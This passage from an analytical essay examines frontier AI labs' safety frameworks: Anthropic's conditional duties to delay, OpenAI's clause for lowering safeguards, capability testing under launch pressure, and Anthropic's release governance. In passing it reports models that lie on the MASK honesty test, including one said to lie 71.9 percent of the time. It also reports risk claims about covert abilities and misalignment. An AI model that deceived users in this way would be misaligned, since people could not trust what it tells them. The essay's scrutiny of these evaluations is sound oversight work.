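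Williams and Freund think the roadmap makes it easier to judge whether Anthropic is working toward its recommendations, but they wanted more firm commitments alongside it. Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. Such measures would burden the company far less than a halt, and competition is a weak reason for leaving them out.

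### When Anthropic must delay

Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Only two can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model or will soon develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty requires clear evidence to begin, but it lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A long delay may also end the duty, because it gives rivals time to catch up.

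Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection before going on. This duty does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument.

Under the remaining commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any significantly better protection that a competitor has adopted and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It need not delay anything in the meantime.

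Suppose that Anthropic and one rival both have highly capable models and the rival can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors are not all careful, so neither duty to delay applies. People who worry about AI competition fear this kind of race most, and it may also be the most likely situation. Anthropic made clear in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in this case, and it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so where its models' safety warranted it.

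The November announcement makes these conditions more pressing but doesn't settle whether they apply. Anthropic decided that its overall progress had met the threshold, but it did not name a highly capable model and was still "evaluating the implications". Even if it is about to develop one, it would need clear evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information about its competitors and will have to use its judgment.

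Anthropic has made one firmer promise outside its framework. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would add only twelve weeks in total.

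He is right that this is little time to study a dangerous model, but the waiting period is a better-designed promise than the duties in the framework. It is fixed at 14 days and does not depend on what a rival does, so an assessor inside the company could check whether staff kept to it. Anthropic can also sell the new model during those 14 days, so the promise costs less to keep than a promise to delay a launch.

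### Lowering safeguards because of a rival

By contrast, OpenAI promises strong safeguards for every High or Critical model but reserves the right to weaken them if a competitor develops or releases such a model without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when it appeared. According to the framework and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must rigorously confirm that the rival has changed the level of danger, judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

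The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders will at least know when OpenAI has used the clause. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on the least careful company. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI stood at 80 when a competitor released an equally capable model at 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still be the more protective. The condition on overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and "meaningfully" is not quantified. If several labs had the same clause, each could truthfully argue that its own adjustment added little risk, even if the adjustments together added a lot.

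Anthropic's equivalent is marginal-risk analysis, which considers the risk one lab adds beyond what other companies' models impose anyway. It applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and decides to continue partly because its share of that risk is small. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about how its models and protections compare with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

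Anthropic has to explain more than OpenAI does, and to more people. In particular, it has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. Such an acknowledgement would give regulators and journalists something to act on. But Anthropic does not have to show that continuing leaves overall risk no higher, or that its safeguards remain better than its rivals'. OpenAI's conditions are stricter on paper. Because Anthropic's provision works mainly through disclosure, its effect depends on whether anyone reacts to what the company discloses.

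Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's earlier policies had an escape clause too. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under those policies Anthropic started with high requirements and could lower them, as OpenAI still does. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and it now starts with lower requirements and raises them if it has a clear lead or if others do the same. The two designs could lead to the same safeguards, but a lab that starts with lower requirements can keep them without explanation, whereas it would have to explain a decision to weaken higher ones.

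### Whether pausing alone would make things worse

Anthropic defends its approach with a collective-action argument. The danger to the world comes from all frontier labs together, so no single lab can remove it. If a careful lab paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do safety research or influence events. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

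An example with illustrative numbers shows what must be true for the argument to work. If a careful lab and its rival both proceed, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, of which the careful lab contributes 2 points and the rival 8.

| What happens | Risk from the careful lab | Risk from its rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both proceed | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| The careful lab pauses and the rival carries on as before | 0% | 8% | 8% |
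| The careful lab pauses and loses its influence on the rival | 0% | 11% | 11% |

In the 11 percent case, the rival takes more risks once the careful lab pauses, because the careful lab had been restraining it through the Race to the Top that Amodei describes. The pause itself removes 2 points of risk, so it increases total risk whenever the rival's risk rises by more than 2 points, which here means by more than a quarter.

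A lab will not know in advance which case it faces. If *p* is the probability that it loses its influence, the expected risk after a pause is:

8% × (1 − *p*) + 11% × *p* = 8% + 3*p* percentage points

This is higher than 10 percent only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A lab that thought both outcomes equally likely would expect a risk of 9.5 percent, so it should pause if it cared only about reducing the risk.

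Labs also have a different reason to keep going, which is easy to confuse with this one. In the 8 percent case, a pause makes everybody safer, but the lab that pauses alone loses sales and ends up in a weaker position. That is a good reason to want regulation that binds every lab. Only the 11 percent case supports the conclusion that the world is better off if the careful lab continues.

The choice between 8 and 11 depends on the lab's estimate of its own influence, and the lab earns money if the answer is 11. Its staff may be sincere and still find the convenient answer more convincing. They also can't test the estimate, just as outsiders can't test whether Anthropic has made its industry safer. The rival can reason the same way. If each lab thinks it is the careful one, both will conclude that the world needs them to continue, and the risk will stay at 10 percent even though a joint pause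 would have removed most of it.

The collective-action argument is much stronger against an indefinite solo halt than against a delay. A lab that stopped for years would probably lose most of its customers and much of its influence, but one that held back a single model for three months would still have its existing products, its researchers and its reputation. Anthropic's revenue kept growing even in a quarter when OpenAI appeared to be ahead.

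The example also leaves out the possibility that a pause would change what others do. A lab that gives up billions of dollars because it fears its own model sends a stronger signal than any report could. Williams and Freund think a pause could have spurred others to deal with the collective problem. If a pause persuaded the rival or a government to cut the rival's risk from 8 percent to 5, the total would fall to 5 percent. Williams and Freund still largely accept Anthropic's justification, because they consider the collective-action problem real. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than others, partly because they already thought the company unlikely to keep it. They also argue that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for strong regulation.

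The argument is logically valid, and a lab that paused alone could plausibly do harm in some circumstances. But a lab that relies on this argument should publish its estimate of its own influence and let people without a stake in the company challenge it.

### Fixed lists and strong arguments

Frameworks also differ in how they describe adequate protection. A lab can commit in advance to a list of measures, or promise to make a convincing argument, once the model exists, that the risk is low. Anthropic has moved toward the second approach. It found that listing specific controls for future levels of ability was "overly rigid", and it now uses AI Safety Levels only to describe protections it already has.

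Anthropic has some good evidence for this view. Its 2023 policy required testers to use 1 percent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and to keep a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the danger level. By 2024 Anthropic had concluded that specific methods like these can become outdated as research moves on, and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be. A lab that follows an outdated list may spend months on measures that no longer help, and miss a threat that nobody foresaw when it wrote the list.

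The great advantage of a list is that other people can check it. If a lab promises a particular filter and a specific limit on who can copy the weights, an auditor can find out whether they exist. An engineer can also point to the list when a manager wants to launch without them. But a fixed rule can still be weak. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a model that lied in almost half of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty, because the limit was one in two. Anyone could check that number, but it is a very low standard for a system that millions of people use.

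Arguments can take much more into account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims in its case about misaligned models. It claims, for example, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims are weaker, such as that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can examine each step of the argument, which they can't do with a list of controls that gives no reasons. But they have no set standard for judging whether the argument is strong enough, because Anthropic has not fixed in advance what likelihoods would be sufficient.

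OpenAI has a similar problem. It promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* Zach Stein-Perlman objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He otherwise found the 2025 version better structured than its predecessor and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the better structure does not help much if OpenAI decides at the end how sure it needs to be.

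Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and writes that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Flexible standards favour the company until someone outside it has the power to make that decision.

The best design probably combines a fixed list of minimum protections, which the lab cannot argue its way out of, with an argument covering whatever the list misses. Anthropic comes close to this for known chemical and biological weapons, where it promises protections at least as robust as ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. It has no comparable minimum for automated research, where it expects the danger to grow fastest.

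### Wording that makes a promise soft

Small phrases often decide how much a framework binds the company that wrote it. These come from the Anthropic and OpenAI texts:

- "We will strive" and "a significant effort" describe trying. The lab keeps its promise even if it fails.
- "We would strongly consider pausing" obliges the company to think about a pause.
- "Until and unless we no longer believe" lets the lab's own opinion end the duty.
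- "This will likely require" comes before many of Anthropic's recommended protections. It turns a list of requirements into a forecast of what a lab might need.
- "In the spirit of our recommendations" allows an argument that resembles the standard without meeting it.
- "Sufficiently", "significantly" and "meaningfully" leave the amount open unless a number follows.
- "As needed" appears in both of Anthropic's duties to delay, and Anthropic decides what is needed.

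Some of this caution is honest. A company that can't guarantee a result against determined attackers shouldn't claim that it can, and a precise promise about a technology nobody understands well may turn out to be the wrong one. Soft wording becomes a problem when it is used to describe when the company must hold back a launch.

One way to test a lab's promise is to ask what an outsider would have to see to know the lab had broken it. Outsiders could check several of Anthropic's promises this way. It must publish a Risk Report at least every six months, share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and disclose each redaction in the public version. A missed report would be obvious. But outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had broken its duty to delay a dangerous model, because they would have to know what it believed about its lead. Its firmest promises now mostly concern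 what it reports and to whom, whereas in the 2025 version of the same policy it described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

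## Testing a model when its launch is waiting

A capability threshold has no effect until the lab decides, based on its own tests, that a model has reached it. The lab often makes this decision in the last weeks before a launch, when a delay costs the most.

### What the testers do

Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons illustrate the method. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a long technical document about the model and its tests. The cheapest tests it describes are automated. The model answers questions or works through a task, and the testers score the result against a threshold they have set. They mostly use a "helpful-only" version, from which the developer has removed the safeguards, so that they don't mistake a refusal for ignorance. They also give the model search tools and biology software, study its failures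 and rewrite the prompts.

Red-teaming relies on experts. For Opus 4, staff from the consultancy Deloitte with biosecurity experience questioned the model over three days about the hard steps in making a weapon. They then reported on whether releasing it without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, a judgment they made without a pass mark. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

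An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. But writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial.

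The table gives some of the results for Opus 4.

| Test | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% suggests safety; above 80% suggests danger | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the bar, as was the previous model |
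| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |

These results support different conclusions, and no formula combines them. Anthropic's specialists write up the evidence and colleagues comment on it. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how it affects the company's risk assessment.

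### Proving danger and ruling it out

Anthropic used to sort its tests by what they could show. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, because the model fails at something any dangerous model could do. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but it has to be much closer to the real task and the model has to succeed reliably, so it usually requires a trial with people. Most of the tests in 2025 were rule-out tests.

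Easy capability tests worked well for ruling out danger while models were too weak to pass them. When a stronger model passes, the tests can no longer rule out danger, but they don't prove it either. The tests that might prove it are slow, expensive or, in the case of a real weapon, impossible to run. As a result, there are more and more models that labs can't show to be either safe or dangerous.

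The uplift trial illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. If that margin is a plausible range, the internet group's true average could be anywhere from 12 to 38 percent. Keeping the Opus 4 group at 63 percent, the uplift would lie between these values:

63 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.7 and 63 ÷ 12 ≈ 5.3

A trial with so few people can't distinguish the lower value, which is comfortably acceptable, from the higher one, which is past the point of significant added risk. Anthropic was right to treat 2.53 as too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out danger.

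By April 2026 the gap had widened. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", meaning it scored too high for the tests to be informative. The company had to rely more on trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its own staff, which it called inherently subjective. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it applied the matching safeguards without settling the question.

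Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for novel weapons, and it gave fairly good reasons. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic would have treated it as a warning if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. None did, and the median rating was 2. In another trial, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, while people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

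However, trials like these can take longer than a launch schedule allows. For this reason, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and used automated scores to argue that the final version was about equally capable. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell below the novel-weapons threshold, and MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, drew attention to how much the company depended on tests that need many people. If a lab releases models every few months, it has less time to run each new trial, while the automated tests that could replace the trial become less informative.

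Tests for automated research have the same problem. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out its threshold for AI research ability, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two months later, Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by more than the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI speeding up its research, so it judged the model to be below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

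### The precautionary switch to ASL-3

Under the rules that applied in May 2025, Anthropic had to apply the higher standard unless it had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold. An unclear result therefore required the higher standard, even if nobody had proved that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 on that basis. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had not determined whether the model needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic ruled out the danger for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70 times, and did not require ASL-3 for it.

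The ASL-3 classifiers blocked only a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also had more than 100 security controls. For instance, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. About a week before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders that the security standard was meant to stop.

This is one of the best examples of a safety framework working, because the company added protection even though the evidence was unclear. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without such a policy. He is less sure the result justified all the effort.

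The switch was also manageable. Anthropic had expected it since its previous model, had built the protections by launch day, and described the extra computing they required as moderate. The episode is therefore good evidence that a lab will accept the burden of available safeguards when it is in doubt, but little evidence about whether a lab would hold back a finished model for months because the safeguards did not exist.

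### An illustrative decision

Without a rule like this, a lab that looked only at its own finances would often skip the safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests leave a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. Assume also that safeguards would cost $200 million and prevent all of the harm. Without them, a dangerous model causes $10 billion of harm. The lab bears 5 percent of that through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

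The lab's expected loss without safeguards: 20% × 5% × $10 billion = $100 million

Society's expected loss without safeguards: 20% × $10 billion = $2 billion

The safeguards would cost the lab $200 million and spare it a loss of only $100 million, so it has a financial reason not to adopt them, even though they would prevent losses to society worth ten times their cost.

The chance of danger at which the safeguards start to pay for themselves is also very different:

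For the lab: $200 million ÷ $500 million = 40%

For society: $200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2%

If the chance that a model is dangerous is between 2 and 40 percent, safeguards serve the public interest but not the lab's financial interest. Unclear test results are likely to fall in this range. Requiring safeguards unless the lab can rule out danger comes close to what is best for the public, while requiring them only after danger is proven comes closer to what is best for the lab's finances.

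The lab also has little financial reason to improve its tests. A trial that could at most raise its estimate from 20 to 30 percent would not change its decision, so the lab would gain nothing financially by paying for it.

A delay makes the difference larger. If the safeguards took an extra week to build, and that week cost $600 million as in the earlier illustration of Anthropic's sales, the total cost would be $800 million. The lab's share of the harm is only $500 million, so it would lose money by waiting even if it were certain that the model was dangerous. The safeguards would still be worth their cost to society if the chance that the model was dangerous were above 8 percent.

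Real labs don't decide on money alone. Many of their staff care about the 95 percent of the harm that the lab wouldn't bear, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may take it into account. Stricter liability would also help. At a 20 percent chance of danger, the safeguards would be in the lab's financial interest once it had to bear more than 10 percent of the harm.

### Pressure on the people who judge

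Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives an unusually frank account of this conflict inside Anthropic as it prepared for the capability thresholds above ASL-3. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that level. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

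Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, and similar pressure to say that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Williams and Freund also accept that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

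His account of the pressure is credible because it reflects badly on his employer, although it also supports a policy change he had been pushing for. His belief that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls is weaker evidence, because people who reach a convenient conclusion under pressure usually think the evidence led them there. He himself writes that the old policy was distorting the company's risk assessments every day.

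Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. More than nine months after the switch to ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from known weapons was high. Karnofsky fears that a lab that paused in this situation would seem to be raising a false alarm.

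Anthropic dealt with the pressure by reducing the consequences of crossing its thresholds. Karnofsky expected this to make the company's reports more honest, and its announcement in November that it had crossed the automated-research threshold fits that prediction. But this was easier to admit because it no longer forced Anthropic to stop. The company could instead have kept the original consequence and let someone with no stake in the launch judge the evidence.

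Launch schedules can also put pressure on testers by leaving them less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, when it had once given them months. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

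Automation can save a lot of time on question sets, so a shorter testing period does not have to mean a worse test. It helps less with finding abilities that nobody thought to write a question about, or with trials in which people need days to work. Even Anthropic, which set its own deadlines, admitted in its 2024 review that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that there was little risk it had seriously underestimated its models.

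The lab also chooses its outside testers. Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. This was the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A tester may hesitate to write a harsh report if it depends on the company for access to the next model.

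### Two releases of 2026

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the strongest recent case of a lab holding back a model it could have sold. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work and did not put it on general sale.

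Wider access was to depend on whether Anthropic could build good enough safeguards. On 9 June it opened a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The model's safeguards sometimes interfered with harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes the restricted Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of security workers and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic did the same in September, putting Fable 5.1 on general sale and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

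*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has since said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety. His figure is roughly right if he counts from the first internal use in February, about three and a half months before the June release. Some of that time would have gone on ordinary testing anyway. Even so, Anthropic had a much stronger model than its previous best and chose not to sell it widely, which is better evidence of restraint than its dispute with the Pentagon. Its revenue still more than doubled that quarter, so a company with other good products can evidently restrict its best one for a while and keep growing.

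Anthropic's framework did not require any of this. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Good judgment can protect the public where a framework has a gap. But no rule would have stopped Anthropic from selling the model in April, and another company's managers, or the same managers in a worse financial quarter, might have done so.

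When Anthropic postponed its next model's initial training from November to January, it had no finished model waiting to launch, so nobody had to turn down sales because of a disappointing test. The postponement could still delay a later launch and cost a significant amount of money. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve alignment and the security of its weights, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. He may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

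OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was more contentious. It was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and critics argued that the Preparedness Framework also required safeguards against misalignment at that rating. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

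OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It said this model could not, but also that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text was not ambiguous. Even on OpenAI's reading, the company treated an ability it couldn't measure well as absent. A lab that required itself to rule out danger would have had to apply the safeguards.

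### Reading a lab's assessment sceptically

Readers who have only the published documents can still look for warning signs, such as a lab dropping or discounting a test after a model does too well on it. In 2025 Anthropic used a data-cleaning task to check whether its models could do software work that takes a person two to eight hours. The threshold was a 20 percent success rate, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or about 33 percent. Anthropic reported the result, then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the ability.

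This was less suspicious than it sounds, because crossing that bar mainly meant that ASL-3 security should be in place or close to it, and Anthropic was already introducing it. Opus 4 also solved only 16.6 of 42 harder software problems on average, short of the required half. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic left out biology tests that an earlier model had saturated and dropped another because of problems with its tasks and scoring. It said these tests had previously played only a very limited role. Readers can judge such changes by checking whether the lab published the bad result, whether it replaced the test with a harder one, and whether counting the old result would have had any consequences.

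It is a worse sign if the lab narrows a rule after its model has failed it. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the honesty test MASK, a week after publishing a framework that barred any model lying more than half the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that carries out tasks by itself. xAI could have written an exception for coding models into the framework the week before.

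A reader can spot a late safety document by comparing its date with the model's release date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card, a short report on the model and its safety tests, on 16 April. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety, that the release was experimental and that the documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The card did come out before general availability, but people had already been using the model for about three weeks, and the experimental label did not limit what they could do with it.

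A similar dispute followed Google's update to the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed its safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the update with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model.

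Google may well have done those further tests properly, but readers can't check a statement that tests "confirm" safety without the tests, the passing threshold or the scores. Labs have a fair reason to keep some details about weapons private. Anthropic, for example, withholds some of its biology thresholds and results from the public but shares the full assessment with its outside testers. But protecting those details doesn't require a lab to withhold the number of testers, how long they had, which version of the model they used or how confident the lab is in its conclusion. Readers should expect all of this information when a lab says that a much stronger model is just as safe as the last one.

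## Who can stop a release at Anthropic

After the tests, two people at Anthropic decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. A board of seven directors sits above them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect four of the directors, while Anthropic's founders control most of the shareholder votes.

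### How a decision moves upward

The main document is the Risk Report. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and the officer read it together with comments from colleagues and make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release as a result. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the trust with their decision and the internal comments.

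Ordinarily, the board and the trust hear about a release after management has decided on it. They can object, but management doesn't have to wait for them before releasing the model. Anthropic may also release several models between Risk Reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis, which neither the board nor the trust has to approve.

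Under the policy, the officer approves development and release decisions, and so could stop a launch by refusing to approve it. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, sees that the safety work has enough resources, and decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. But the policy has no rule about who appoints or dismisses the officer, or about what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. A founder would be hard to dismiss or overrule, but also has more money at stake in a launch than almost anyone else.

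The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report when marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other labs already create, plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the trustees' most direct way to block the company's plans. However, the policy leaves open who decides whether the argument played a major role, and interpreting the policy is the officer's job. Suppose a report justifies a release by citing strong safeguards, reassuring tests and two rivals that already sell something similar. Amodei and the officer could treat the last reason as a supporting point and approve the report themselves. The trustees would see the report afterwards and could dispute this, but the decision would already have been made.

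Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, which gives trustees who doubt management's account a second opinion. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But a review does not suspend a release. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, so customers could be using the model for weeks before the review is finished. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

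The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them. The trust has only a right to be consulted. If the trustees refused to approve a report, the board could respond by removing the approval rule.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report and the releases based on it | Chief executive and officer | Object after they have decided |
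| A report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive, officer, board and trust | Refuse approval |
| An outside review of a report | Management, or the trust on its own | Demand one |
| The choice of outside reviewers | Management, after consulting the board | Refuse approval |
| A change to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | Give advice |

Anthropic also describes a check for cyberattacks in its prospectus, although its policy has no threshold for them. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a group called the Frontier Red Team studies before each release whether the model could help attackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict it or keep it off general sale, so it is not committed to any particular response. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this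 work.

### What employees can do

Anthropic promises its employees a process for reporting possible breaches of its policy, anonymously or by name. Staff can choose who receives the report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, keep a record and protect the person who reported it from retaliation.

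The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including those the company could not substantiate, so directors might notice if managers keep dismissing the same complaint. The company must also promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Telling the public is optional, and the policy does not list the trust as a recipient.

The larger weakness is that the process covers only breaches of the policy. If Amodei and the officer follow every step but approve a poorly argued report, an engineer who thinks the launch is reckless has no breach to report. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year similarly covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

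At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, so management can't easily hide a serious problem from the whole company. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Employees who speak out may still lose their careers and some friends.

### The trust, the share classes and the listing

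Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees manage it for a stated aim rather than for particular people, as with most trusts. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It also receives advance notice of certain major actions.

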